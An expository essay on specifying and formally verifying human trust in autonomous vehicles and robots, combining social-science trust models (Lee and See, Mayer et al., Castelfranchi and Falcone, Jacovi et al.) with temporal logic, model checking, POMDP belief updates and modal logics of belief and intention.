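# Specifying Human Trust in Autonomous Systems: Social-Science Models and Formal Methods

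## Trust, reliance and formal verification: the background

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for stating exactly what a system must do and proving that it does so. Engineers apply them to network protocols, pacemakers and, increasingly, robots. Social scientists have models that explain when and why one person trusts another. A small body of research aims to combine these models with formal methods, so that an engineer could write "the passenger's trust must not fall below this level" as a requirement, check a design against it and build a machine that meets it.

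Suppose a self-driving car with a person in the driver's seat comes up behind a stopped truck blocking its lane. The car can change lanes and pass, and the person can either let it or take the wheel. Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) built a route planner around this decision in *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*. The planner can't observe the driver's trust directly, but it can observe takeovers, and drivers with lower trust take over more often.

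In ordinary speech, "trust" can mean the driver's attitude to the car, the act of leaving the car in charge, or the fact that the car deserves to be left in charge. Formal work needs separate words for these because each can be present without the others.

The working definition of trust as an attitude comes from *Trust in Automation*, a research review by Lee and See (2004). It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Trust also depends on the individual's goals, so someone who needs nothing from an autonomous car has no reason to trust or distrust it.

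Reliance is the act, here keeping one's hands off the wheel. Lee and See place trust in a chain taken from social psychology, in which beliefs about the car shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. In the car, a driver may take the wheel because they love driving, or leave the car in charge despite deep misgivings because both hands are busy with a spilled coffee. A takeover is therefore evidence about trust, but sometimes weak evidence, and a planner that treats every takeover as distrust will misjudge how much people trust the car.

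A car's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that would make trusting it correct, whether or not anyone does. In their scenario, Sheng and colleagues assumed that the car handles every incident safely, which drivers did not know beforehand. Its trustworthiness therefore stayed perfect while drivers' trust rose and fell on a seven-point scale. The assumption simplifies the scenario because nobody can trust a flawless car too much. More trust is therefore always better in this scenario, which is not true of cars in general.

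Calibrated trust matches what the system can do. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call "distrust", falls short of them. Lee and See connect overtrust with misuse, as when the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours before the ship ran aground. Undertrust leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers. Both occur in cars. Science in Poland, reporting on a talk by the Oxford computer scientist Marta Kwiatkowska, described some drivers as close to panic with the autopilot on.

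A driver could trust a car the right amount on average and still take over at the wrong moments, because calibration also depends on how trust varies. If the driver's trust barely changes when the car's performance goes from excellent to poor, it has what Lee and See call low resolution. If the driver trusts the car equally around trucks and pedestrians, when it handles only one of them well, that trust has low specificity.

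Researchers disagree about whether trust is an attitude or an intention. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition, widely used in organisation research, describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper on appropriate trust in AI, reconciles the two by proposing that a person forms the intention by weighing the attitude against the perceived risk. Defining trust as an attitude keeps it distinct from everything else that affects what people do. However, an attitude cannot be observed directly, and formal methods were developed for things that an engineer can inspect.

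### How a machine checks a requirement

A formal method starts from a mathematical model of the system. The model usually has *states*, which describe everything relevant about the system at a given moment, and *transitions* between them. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, give the example of a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the robot can try to go east or southeast. If it tries to go east, it succeeds with probability 0.6 and stays where it is with probability 0.4, perhaps because its wheels slip or a person is in the way. A model like this, in which the robot chooses its actions but their outcomes are random, is called a Markov decision process. A rule for choosing the actions is called a strategy, or policy.

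Next comes the specification, a precise statement of what the system must do. Requirements on cars and robots usually concern the order of events, so engineers write them in a temporal logic, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". For the car:

- **Next**: something holds one step from now. *If the driver takes the wheel, then in the next state the car is in manual mode.*
- **Always**: something holds now and at every later step. *The car is always inside its lane or signalling.*
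- **Eventually**: something holds now or at some later step. *The car eventually reaches the station.*
- **Until**: one thing keeps holding up to the moment when another comes true, and the other does come true. *The car stays below 30 km/h until it has passed the school.*

The operators can be nested. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices forever, never enter the conference room while it is occupied, and go to the break room at least once. The first requirement uses "always eventually", which means that at every moment another visit to each office still lies ahead. A probability can also be attached to a whole formula, as in "with probability at least 0.8, the robot reaches its goal within ten steps".

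*Model checking* uses an algorithm to decide whether the model satisfies the specification. In the simplest, non-probabilistic case, the algorithm explores every possible run of the model and either confirms that all of them comply or returns a counterexample, a run that breaks the rule. When the model is probabilistic, it has to calculate how likely the specified behaviour is. Suppose the grid robot must reach the square to its east within two steps with probability at least 0.8, and it always tries to move east. It succeeds on the first attempt with probability 0.6, and on the second, after one failure, with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The total is 0.84, so the requirement holds, though it would fail if the robot were allowed only one step.

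Real models are far larger than six squares. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025), a survey of the field's applications, gives the example of an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol on models with more than ten billion states.

In *theorem proving*, one writes the system and the requirement as mathematical statements and deduces the second from the first, with a computer checking every step. For example, a car travelling at speed *v* with constant braking *b* needs a distance of *v*²/2*b* to stop, so a car that always begins to brake while the gap is larger than this distance never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof covers every speed and every gap, which are infinitely many cases and too many for a state-by-state search. However, a person or a program must find the proof, and a failed attempt yields no counterexample, so the requirement might be false or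 the search might have been poor.

Verification checks whether the requirement holds whatever choices the robot makes, while *synthesis* looks for choices that make it hold, or that make it hold with the highest probability. Given the grid and the specification "avoid the hazard until you reach the goal", the algorithm returns a strategy and its probability of success. Engineers call the result correct by construction. Kwiatkowska and her co-authors report a clear shift towards synthesis in recent years, most visibly in robotics. Synthesis matters most for trust, since a carmaker wants to find out how to keep drivers happy as well as whether they will be unhappy.

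### Reasoning about what the car cannot observe

Unlike the grid robot's position, the driver's trust is hidden from the car. The standard model for this situation is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which part of the state is hidden and the planner works from a *belief*, a probability distribution over the hidden part's possible values. As evidence arrives, the planner updates the belief using Bayes' rule. It multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the evidence under that possibility, then rescales the results to sum to one.

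In this example, which uses made-up figures, trust is either high or low, and the planner starts with a probability of 0.6 that it is high. High-trust drivers take over at a stopped truck 10% of the time and low-trust drivers 50% of the time. If the driver takes over, multiplying each starting probability by the takeover rate gives 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 for high trust and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 for low trust, so the probability of high trust falls to 0.06 / 0.26, or about 0.23. If the driver does not take over, the same calculation gives 0.54 / 0.74, or about 0.73, which is a much smaller change from 0.6.

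Now suppose that high-trust drivers also take over often, say 40% of the time, because many of them like driving. The same takeover then moves the belief only from 0.60 to 0.55, because reliance depends on more than trust. Everything the planner can infer about trust depends on the takeover rates for high-trust and low-trust drivers, which come from studies of people and cannot be derived from logic.

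A formal proof covers only the model, a limit long known in formal methods. *From Trust-by-Design to Continuous Trust in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this point to organisations that combine software, people and devices. Such a system can fail even when its software is verified, because a person errs or a device breaks. Robots controlled by neural networks add another difficulty because, as Manganaris and colleagues explain, these networks are hard to analyse with traditional formal methods. Including the driver's mind in the model partly addresses the first problem by bringing the person within the proof, but it also adds the component engineers know least about.

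### The Oxford programme

Much of the work on trust as a formal property comes from Oxford. Morteza Lahijanian and Marta Kwiatkowska, both then in the university's computer science department, published *Social Trust* (2016) at a symposium on cross-disciplinary challenges for autonomous systems. They argued that recent accidents, including a fatal Tesla crash, showed that better engineering alone would not make partnerships between people and robots safe and productive. They called for other disciplines to help build a theory of "social trust", the kind that governs relations between people. The theory would provide a way to express and reason about trust when humans and robots decide whether to cooperate or compete.

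Accidents of over-reliance are a good reason to study reliance, but not necessarily to develop a logic of trust. A carmaker might instead respond by monitoring the driver's eyes or confining the autopilot to roads it handles well. The paper's broader argument is stronger. If trust affects whether and how people use a robot, a designer who leaves it out has an incomplete picture of the system.

This research took place within a programme already under way, *Mobile Autonomy: Enabling a Pervasive Technology of the Future*, which ran from March 2015 to February 2020. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, funded it with a £5 million grant, according to The Engineer's *UK research aims for pervasive mobile robotics*, and the partners included Nissan, Network Rail and the UK Space Agency. The roboticist Paul Newman led the programme, with Kwiatkowska in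 charge of its Safety, Trust and Integrity part.

The programme's documents use "trust" in more than one sense. The Oxford Robotics Institute's *Mobile Autonomy* page lists "operational trust" beside safety, durability, scale and cost, as a property to build into machines. The University of Oxford's *Mobile Autonomy Programme Grant* page illustrates a trustworthy decision with a rescue robot that can locate a victim precisely. This is trustworthiness in the fairly ordinary sense of accuracy. In his winter 2017 article *Defining trust helps robots behave*, Lahijanian starts instead from the question of how a parent can trust a driverless car to take their child to school. His research questions follow from this one and still describe the field well.

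1. **How to quantify trust.** Kwiatkowska's *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions* (2017) gives the example of an agent with "99% trust" in another's ability or willingness to do a task, which treats trust as a probability. Sheng and colleagues averaged questionnaire answers into a score from 1 to 7. Nothing guarantees that the two numbers track the same thing.
2. **How to model its change.** Trust at the third obstacle depends on what happened at the first two. In Sheng and colleagues' data it was more likely to rise when people left the car in charge, and tended to stay level or fall when they took over.
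3. **Which logic can express statements about trust.** Ordinary temporal logic has no operator for one agent's attitude to another. Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, proposed one that does, called PRTL*.
4. **How to verify such statements** for a given partnership between a person and a machine.
5. **How to design a system that guarantees them.** Lahijanian presents this as the more prominent of the last two questions.

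Synthesis can guarantee that a strategy satisfies a formula in a model. If the model describes how trust changes on average across a hundred other people, the guarantee holds for that average, but the actual user's trust may change very differently.

### What an engineer might specify

A requirement "about trust" could concern the truster's mental state, the truster's expected behaviour or the trustee's trustworthiness. These three kinds of requirement need quite different evidence, even though their formulas can look much alike.

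**The truster's mental state.** Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, put trust itself into the requirement. Their car must visit three junctions in order. The driver's trust must never drop below 2 on the seven-point scale, and on arrival the planner must assign a probability of at least one half to trust of 6 or 7. They write this as

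(¬LowTrust) U ◇(J₁ ∧ ◇(J₂ ∧ ◇(J₃ ∧ HighTrust))),

where ¬ is "not", ∧ is "and", U is "until", ◇ is "eventually" and J₁ to J₃ are the junctions.

Under the standard meaning of "until", this formula does not enforce the lower limit on trust. On any journey that will eventually complete the tour with high trust at the end, the part after U is already true at the start. The "until" is satisfied at once, and trust may then sink as low as it likes along the way. The definition of LowTrust has a second fault: as printed, it is true only when the probability of trust level 1 exceeds one, which never happens. The repair is not difficult. Lower that threshold, and write

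¬LowTrust U (J₁ ∧ (¬LowTrust U (J₂ ∧ (¬LowTrust U (J₃ ∧ HighTrust))))).

Precise notation makes it possible to find such a mistake, but a synthesis algorithm would have computed the best strategy for the formula as written, without flagging the mistake.

The repaired formula still refers to the planner's belief about trust. If that belief is wrong, the requirement can be satisfied while the driver is terrified. The specification therefore needs evidence that some instrument measures trust, and that the model of how trust changes predicts the instrument's readings, preferably for the individual driver.

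A requirement could instead specify the truster's expected behaviour, for example "with probability at least 0.9, the driver does not take over at a stopped vehicle." Every term is observable, so the requirement can be tested without a questionnaire, using a record of what drivers do in the situations where the car will operate. Sheng and colleagues' planner relies on predictions of this sort. It models trust as a hidden variable to make them, because they found that a model with trust fits people's takeover choices better than one without. A behavioural requirement cannot distinguish a driver who has judged the car correctly from one who has stopped paying attention, since neither takes over.

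**The trustee's trustworthiness.** Here the formula does not mention the person who trusts the system: "with probability at least 0.9999, the car passes a stopped vehicle without contact." Engineers already know how to gather the evidence, which consists of proofs about the software, tests and failure records. Deciding what to require is harder. In *On Specifying for Trustworthiness*, a roadmap from a British research programme, Ramamoorthy, Ringert and colleagues (2022) argue that one must first specify what a system needs to count as trustworthy, and they look for the answer in areas as different as security and regulation. Passengers could still be frightened by a car that met every such requirement.

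Calibrated trust is a relation between the driver's mind and the car's abilities, so it does not fit under any one of these. An unreliable car would satisfy a lower limit on trust if its soothing voice made the driver trust it. To rule that car out, the specification has to compare trust with capability, which requires a common scale. It is not obvious, however, what success rate a driver has in mind when rating their trust 5 out of 7.

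## Conceptual analysis: what models of interpersonal trust contain

Anyone comparing a driver's trust with a car's success rate must first decide what that trust consists of. Researchers who formalise trust usually borrow one of four accounts, from organisation research, work on software agents, political theory and the study of automation. The first three mainly describe trust in someone who has intentions, and it is doubtful whether a car has any.

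### Willingness to be vulnerable

*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects that party to do something that matters, whether or not one can monitor or control them. For example, an employee who admits a costly mistake to a manager is vulnerable because the admission gives the manager a chance to do harm.

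This makes trust different from predictability. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and employees keep bad news to themselves because they expect the punishment. This example is a problem for defining trust as the probability of some behaviour. Trust also differs from cooperation, since people cooperate with colleagues they distrust if a powerful manager would punish any harm those colleagues did.

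Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three qualities that the truster perceives in the trustee. *Ability* is skill within a domain, so a brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important customer. *Benevolence* is the extent to which the trustee wants to do the truster good, apart from selfish gain. *Integrity* is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. A mentor who is able and known for integrity, but has no attachment to a junior colleague, might use the colleague's confession in whatever way most helps the company. A kind mentor without ability could wreck the colleague's career by telling the wrong people. Trust also depends on the truster's general *propensity to trust*, which matters most before the truster has any evidence about the trustee.

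The model already describes part of an algorithm. The truster compares trust with the perceived risk of the situation, takes the risk if trust is greater, and revises their view of the trustee's ability, benevolence and integrity in light of the outcome. But the model has no common unit for trust and risk, and no rule for deciding which of the three qualities to credit when things go well, so a formaliser has to invent both.

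Some evidence supports the three-part analysis in workplaces. Mayer and Davis (1999), in *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management*, followed employees for 14 months and found that a more acceptable appraisal system raised their trust in top management. Perceived ability, benevolence and integrity mediated the effect. It is less clear whether people judge a machine on all three, because the model applies only to a party whom the truster sees as acting "with volition". Under this model, a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust it. A self-driving car falls somewhere between the rain and a manager in how much volition it appears to have.

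### Beliefs about the trustee's mind

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) argues, against economists and game theorists, that trust is more than a probability estimate. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had defined trusting someone as thinking they are likely enough to benefit us, or at least not harm us, that we would consider cooperating with them. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that the word "trust" then adds nothing to the word "risk", and that economists should stop using it. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that this would follow if trust were only a probability, but they deny that it is. A father who worries about the young man accompanying his daughter, for example, asks his son about the man's character and upbringing rather than the probability of an assault, because any sensible estimate of that probability has to be based on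 such facts.

In their model an agent *x* trusts an agent *y* to bring about a goal *g* by performing an action. Trust therefore requires a goal, together with some beliefs:

- **Competence:** *y* is able to do it.
- **Disposition:** *y* will actually do it.
- **Dependence:** *x* needs *y*, or is at least better off relying on *y* than not.
- **Fulfilment:** *g* will come about, thanks to *y*.

If *y* has a mind, *x* must also believe that *y* intends to act, will not waver and is confident that it can act. Castelfranchi and Falcone call trust the mental counterpart of delegation, in which *x* hands part of a plan to *y*. Logicians, including Hübner, Ben-Naim and colleagues, have since built formulas from these components.

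Castelfranchi and Falcone also give a number for how much *x* trusts *y*. Each factor is the strength of one of *x*'s beliefs, between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence.

Suppose a traveller asks a friend for a lift to the airport. The traveller is sure that the friend will not waver once decided, and puts the friend's driving ability and intention to come at 0.9 each, but the chance of clear roads at only 0.5. Castelfranchi and Falcone's formula multiplies these values to give 0.405. It gives the same result for a second friend who is just as able and unwavering but has only a 0.5 chance of intending to come, on a day when the chance of clear roads is 0.9. Castelfranchi and Falcone insist that such cases differ, because people may delegate in one and not in the other, and because the remedies differ. The traveller can leave earlier to avoid traffic,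 but must persuade or remind a reluctant friend. The product alone does not show this difference, so anyone who uses the formula should also keep the separate factors.

They also assume that the factors are independent, which is hard to reconcile with the belief about self-confidence, because people who doubt that they can do something often do not intend to try. When ability and intention are positively correlated, multiplying their separate probabilities understates the chance that *y* has both.

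### Encapsulated interest

The political theorist Russell Hardin emphasized motive. In his 2002 book *Trust and Trustworthiness*, as quoted in the research project InterPARES Trust's collection of definitions, one person trusts another because the other values continuing their relationship and so has a selfish reason to look after the first person's interests. Hardin calls this *encapsulated interest*. *The practice of trust* treats Hardin's view and that of Mayer and colleagues as extensions of Gambetta's probability, with different grounds for the expectation.

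The truster's knowledge limits how well this works. Hardin, in *The Street-Level Epistemology of Trust*, argues that rational people have to decide using the knowledge they have, and that bad early experience may leave someone less able to trust later. Certainty about the other person's interests does not help either. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, takes up Hardin's example of holding a gun to someone's head, where one knows very well what the other person wants and trust is irrelevant.

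The account is convenient for game theorists because it needs only payoffs and the prospect of future interaction. It is weaker at explaining why people are trustworthy when they don't expect to meet again, as when a taxi driver with no relationship to protect returns a wallet to a tourist about to fly home.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See adapted this kind of analysis to machines. They distinguish three types of information on which people can base their trust in automation. *Performance* is what the automation does and how reliably. *Process* is how it works, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended. They match performance to ability, process to integrity and purpose to benevolence.

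Ability keeps almost all of its meaning when applied to automation, but benevolence and integrity lose a good deal. A gambler can understand perfectly well that a slot machine is being used exactly as its designer intended and still learn nothing about anyone's goodwill. Similarly, someone can understand an algorithm thoroughly and object to the principle behind it. Lee and See do say that purpose includes a perceived "positive orientation" towards the user, but knowing what a machine is for does not establish that orientation.

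Experiments suggest that people's trust in machines rests mostly on perceived competence, the part of interpersonal trust that translates well. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* reports two experiments with operators of a simulated industrial process. Models of trust between people captured some important aspects of the operators' trust in the machinery, but their trust ratings depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. However, people have little reason to wonder about a process controller's motives, and they might have more reason to do so with a talking robot.

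### Formal counterparts

A formaliser has to replace each of these components with something that a mathematical model can contain.

| Component | Formal counterpart | What the counterpart leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Ability, competence, performance | Probability that the trustee succeeds at a named task if it tries | How far the truster extends this judgement to other tasks |
| Disposition, willingness, persistence | Strategy: the action the trustee chooses in each state | The reasons for the choice, and whether they will last |
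| Benevolence | Utility: the weight that the trustee puts on the truster's gains | Attachment to this particular person, and why the weight is there |
| Integrity, process | Norm: a rule that the trustee's strategy never breaks | Whether the truster accepts the rule |
| Encapsulated interest | Utility: the value to the trustee of future dealings | Good conduct when there will be no future dealings |
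| Purpose | Assumption about the conditions of use | Whether the designer's purpose serves the truster |
| Dependence | Utility: what the truster gains by relying on the trustee rather than the best alternative | Whether the truster knows the alternatives |
| Fulfilment | Probability that the goal comes about | Whether the trustee or luck brought it about |
| Accepted vulnerability | Threshold: the greatest risk or loss the truster will take on | Willingness that never leads to action, and exposure without willingness |
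| Propensity to trust | Prior probability, before any evidence | Its influence on how the truster reads later evidence |

**Benevolence.** A utility function can represent benevolence surprisingly well, provided the modeller gets the whole function right. Suppose a mentor who covers for a junior colleague's mistake loses 1 and spares the colleague a loss of 5. Anna gives the colleague's losses a weight of 0.3, so covering is worth 1.5 to her. Ben doesn't care about the colleague but gets a bonus of 2 if his team's record is clean. Carla expects future dealings with the colleague to be worth 2, which makes her the kind of trustee Hardin describes. All three cover for the mistake, so an observer couldn't tell their motives apart. However, Ben would stop if the firm scrapped the bonus and Carla would stop if the colleague resigned, while Anna would help in either case.

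If an engineer writes Anna's 0.3 into a car's planner as a weight on the passenger's comfort, the car will behave like Anna. But the maker may have chosen the weight because comfortable passengers buy more cars, which is Ben's reason. Mayer and colleagues' definition excludes that motive, and the planner's utility function does not record it.

**Integrity** requires that the trustee follow certain rules and that the truster find those rules acceptable. A model checker can verify only the first condition, for example that a car's strategy never breaks the rule "always protect the occupants first". Whether the rule is acceptable depends on the truster. A passenger may accept it while a pedestrian objects, so the same car has integrity for the passenger but not for the pedestrian. A specification of integrity would therefore have to identify the truster and the rules that truster accepts.

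Verification also makes it harder to infer integrity from behaviour. Mayer and colleagues point out that a strong control system can stop trust from developing, because people attribute good behaviour to the controls. A synthesised strategy is an extreme case because the car cannot break the rule within the model, so its compliance is no evidence of integrity. An engineer may reasonably reply that the passenger is better off with the proof, but that is a reason to do without the integrity component of trust and does not help to formalise it.

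**Accepted vulnerability** is a threshold in Mayer and colleagues' model, where people act when trust exceeds perceived risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a cap on acceptable damage, so a person may refuse a danger that seems intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the reward. Taken literally, a cap that excludes death would rule out every car journey, even when the person is driving. The cap only makes sense when weighed against the person's alternatives, so a model also needs the dependence component.

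The larger difficulty is that people must see a risk in order to accept it. Mayer and colleagues adopt the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence, in which someone who leaves home each morning without considering whether to carry a weapon shows confidence. By this definition, a driver who has come to believe that the car cannot fail has confidence in it but no longer trusts it, although they might well give it the highest score on a trust questionnaire. A formal model therefore has to represent the driver's estimate of the danger separately from the actual danger. Someone whose only way to work is a driverless shuttle is exposed to the danger whether or not they are willing to accept it.

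### Reliance without betrayal

Several of these gaps stem from one philosophical objection. In a 1986 paper, the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from reliance. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a stool that someone relies on to hold their weight. If the stool collapses, its owner may be hurt and annoyed but will not feel betrayed, because nobody thinks a stool has intentions. People who trust each other can be betrayed. So if a car has no intentions towards its passengers, they can rely on it but cannot trust it. Later work by Katherine Hawley ties trust to the belief that someone will keep their commitments, and cars do not seem to make commitments either.

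Making the car better does not answer this. A flawless car has no more intentions than a bad one.

One could avoid the problem by choosing a broader definition of trust. Lee and See's definition does not mention betrayal. Castelfranchi and Falcone do not require the trustee to have a mind, and in *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems, 1998) they count reliance on objects and tools as the most basic form of trust. This usage is legitimate, but removing every component that needs intentions leaves roughly competence and the probability of a good outcome. Williamson's challenge then applies in full, because if a passenger's trust is only an estimate of the car's reliability, an engineer could specify reliability and predict takeovers without mentioning trust.

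A common reply is that people treat machines socially, whatever philosophers think of it. Lee and See cite research in which dominant users preferred computers that used phrases such as "You should definitely do this", while submissive users preferred more tentative wording. Jacovi and colleagues build this social response into their definition of AI as automation to which the user attributes intent. They call dependence on any other automation reliance rather than trust. Oddly, this means that a passenger who thinks of the car as a sort of chauffeur trusts it, while an engineer in the next seat who thinks of it as software only relies on it.

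The social reply is sound as psychology. If drivers respond to a car partly as they would to a person, a model that predicts their takeovers may need social components. But the reply does not show that this response is correct, as calibrated trust requires. A driver who stays calm because the car "wouldn't hurt me" has a false belief, even if the car is very safe.

A recent version of the argument treats the social response as something to design with. Mazzola, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness*, observe that people readily attribute thoughts and intentions to robots, which can lead them to overestimate the robots but can also make collaboration smoother. They aim for "justified trust", which requires that the robot's abilities meet the person's expectations and that the robot communicates enough for the person to understand its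 behaviour. A robot that glances at the cup it is about to pick up gives people information about its next action, whereas a friendly face unrelated to what the robot does next only raises their trust. Mazzola and colleagues recognise this danger in the case of speech, since a language model's explanation of a robot's behaviour can be convincing without reflecting how the robot reached its decision. Theirs is a position paper without an experiment, so it does not show whether the method works.

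Perhaps passengers trust the carmaker rather than the car, which Jacovi and colleagues call interpersonal trust by proxy and leave outside their definition. A carmaker has intentions, makes promises and can betray its customers, for example by hiding a defect. Hardin's account also fits reasonably well, since the company wants to go on selling cars, although any one passenger's custom is worth little to it. However, model checking the car's software gives no information about the company's motives. Mayer and colleagues' three qualities also may not be the right ones to look for in a company. Lee and See cite research in which employees' trust in a supervisor depended on ability, integrity and benevolence, while their trust in the organisation depended on how supportive and fair it seemed.

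### Trust in a contract

Jacovi and colleagues argue that all trust in AI is trust in a *contract*, a stated behaviour that the person expects of the system. The contract may be accuracy on a certain kind of case, privacy or equal treatment of different groups. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if they perceive it as able to do so and accept vulnerability to what it does, which requires that they see some risk.

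For a formaliser this is very attractive. The contract can be a temporal-logic formula, such as "the car passes the stopped vehicle without contact". Let *p* be the probability that the car keeps it and *b* the probability that the driver gives to the same formula. Now trust and capability are on one scale, which a rating of 5 out of 7 could not provide, and a calibration requirement becomes easy to write:

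|*b* − *p*| ≤ 0.05.

If *p* is 0.999 and the driver's belief *b* is 0.8, the driver undertrusts the car on this contract. The same driver may overtrust the car on another contract, such as stopping for cyclists, so trust is assessed separately for each one. *Trust in AI* (2022) scores trust as the subjective likelihood that a model will succeed on a given contract, based on the available evidence about its behaviour. Researchers still have to measure *b*, which is difficult because drivers are not used to reporting probabilities for formulas.

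*A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) points out that contractual trust can be badly misplaced, because the person's beliefs about the system need not reflect what it can do. Jacovi and colleagues therefore add the notion of *warranted* trust, which is trust caused by the system's trustworthiness. If a user trusted a program because of its polished interface, damaging the program's accuracy would leave that trust unchanged, so the trust is unwarranted. They propose testing for warranted trust by measuring trust, making the system better or worse, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted.

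If the user has no chance to notice the damage before the second measurement, trust will stay the same even if it came entirely from years of good performance. Warranted trust also differs from calibrated trust, though Jacovi and colleagues treat the terms as near equivalents. An engineer who wants both properties has to specify both, because trust can have one without the other. If a driver's *b* follows every change in the car's performance but is always 0.2 too high, the trust is warranted but badly calibrated. The user won over by the interface may happen to have exactly the right *b*, in which case the trust is calibrated but unwarranted.

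Doubts about whether the contract account makes trust specifiable or replaces it with something else come partly from the word "contract". Organisation researchers often regard contracts as what people use when trust is missing, and Mayer and colleagues cite a description of legalistic remedies as "weak, impersonal substitutes for trust". Jacovi and colleagues' contract, however, describes what the person expects and need not involve any means of enforcing it.

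A better reason for doubt is that Jacovi and colleagues want the contract to be explicit. The junior colleague who confesses a mistake trusts the mentor to handle it well, but can't list in advance what that would involve. Benevolence is valuable largely because it covers cases that nobody wrote down. Lee and See likewise think that trust matters most when a system is too complex to understand completely and no procedure fits the situation. Some contracts are also hard to write as a single formula. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several formal measures. These capture different aspects of fairness, and no system can satisfy them all at once.

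Two cars could have the same *p* for every clause in a long contract, even though the maker of one has hidden its crash records. Most people who learned this would trust that car less, and with reason, even if every verified probability stayed the same. A defender of the contract account can add a clause about disclosure, but will have to add another after the next scandal, each time after somebody has already felt betrayed. The new clause also concerns the company, on which Jacovi and colleagues already place the obligation to keep a contract.

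The contract account replaces interpersonal trust with a belief that a machine will do certain named things and a willingness to be vulnerable if it does not. A passenger who only wants to get past a stopped truck may need nothing more. This substitute works less well in circumstances the contract does not mention, and a car on public roads will eventually encounter some of them.

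## Logic and proof: trust as a combination of beliefs and goals

Temporal logic can express a contract such as "the car passes the stopped vehicle without contact", but not the passenger's belief that the car will satisfy it. Two passengers can watch the same events from the same car while only one of them trusts it. Logicians express this difference in modal logic, which has operators for what an agent believes, wants, intends and can do. Castelfranchi and Falcone treat trust as a goal plus certain beliefs about the trustee, and these operators are enough to write their account as a single formula.

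### Operators for minds and actions

Suppose a delivery robot is due to bring medicine that Dana ordered. "Dana believes that the robot is outside" can be true whether or not the robot is there. Modal logic handles this with *possible worlds*, which are complete descriptions of how things might be. The formula Bel(Dana, φ) is true when the statement φ holds in every world compatible with everything Dana believes. If the robot is outside in some of these worlds and at the depot in others, Dana has no belief either way.

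Most logics of trust use a standard logic of belief called KD45. Its agents never hold contradictory beliefs, always know what they do and don't believe, and believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Their beliefs can be false, which is essential because trust can be misplaced. People don't reason as well as the other assumptions require. For example, Dana might know the robot's speed, its distance and the pharmacy's deadline without having worked out that the robot will be late.

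Trust often depends on how something is presented, and such a logic struggles to represent this. *A Logic of Knowledge and Justifications, with an Application to Computational Trust* (Genco, 2024) gives the example of someone who trusts a program from its official website but not a pirated copy with identical code. Genco's logic allows this by making trust depend on the evidence the person knows about. A proof that the two copies are identical does not change the person's trust if they have never seen it.

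Goals work like beliefs, so Choice(Dana, φ) is true when φ holds in every world that fits what Dana has chosen to pursue. Two more operators describe actions. After(robot:d, φ) means φ is true after every possible way for the robot to carry out the delivery *d*. Does(robot:d, φ) means the robot is going to carry out *d* and φ will be true afterwards.

Logicians write "the robot can deliver" as ¬After(robot:d, ⊥), where ⊥ is a contradiction. After(robot:d, φ) means that φ is true after every possible way the robot could carry out the delivery. If the robot has lost a wheel and can't deliver, there are no such ways, so any statement counts as true after all of them, even ⊥. Negating After(robot:d, ⊥) therefore means that the robot has at least one way to deliver. Intention combines two operators. The robot intends to deliver if it does so in every world that fits its choices.

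### The definition, applied to a delivery robot

Herzig, Lorini and colleagues (2010), in *A logic of trust and reputation*, put these pieces together. Let *m* stand for "Dana has the medicine", ⊤ for a statement that is always true, and ◇ for "at some later moment". Dana trusts the robot to deliver the medicine when

Choice(Dana, ◇m) ∧ Bel(Dana, ¬After(robot:d, ⊥) ∧ After(robot:d, m) ∧ Choice(robot, Does(robot:d, ⊤))).

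In words:

- Dana wants to have the medicine.
- She believes that the robot can make the delivery.
- She believes that she will have the medicine if it does.
- She believes that the robot intends to make the delivery.

Dana can lose any one of these beliefs and keep the others. If she hears that the battery is dead, she stops believing that the robot can deliver. If she remembers that the pharmacy has her old address, she still expects a delivery, but to the wrong flat. If the app shows that the robot has gone to serve someone else, she no longer thinks it intends to come. The formula distinguishes these cases, which a single trust score would not. It also does not count a neighbour as trusting the robot if he has the same beliefs about it but no interest in the medicine, because he is only predicting what it will do.

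The robot's "intention" is just the set of possible worlds that fit its plan. The formula represents a person's resolve the same way, so it does not settle whether a machine without real intentions can betray anyone.

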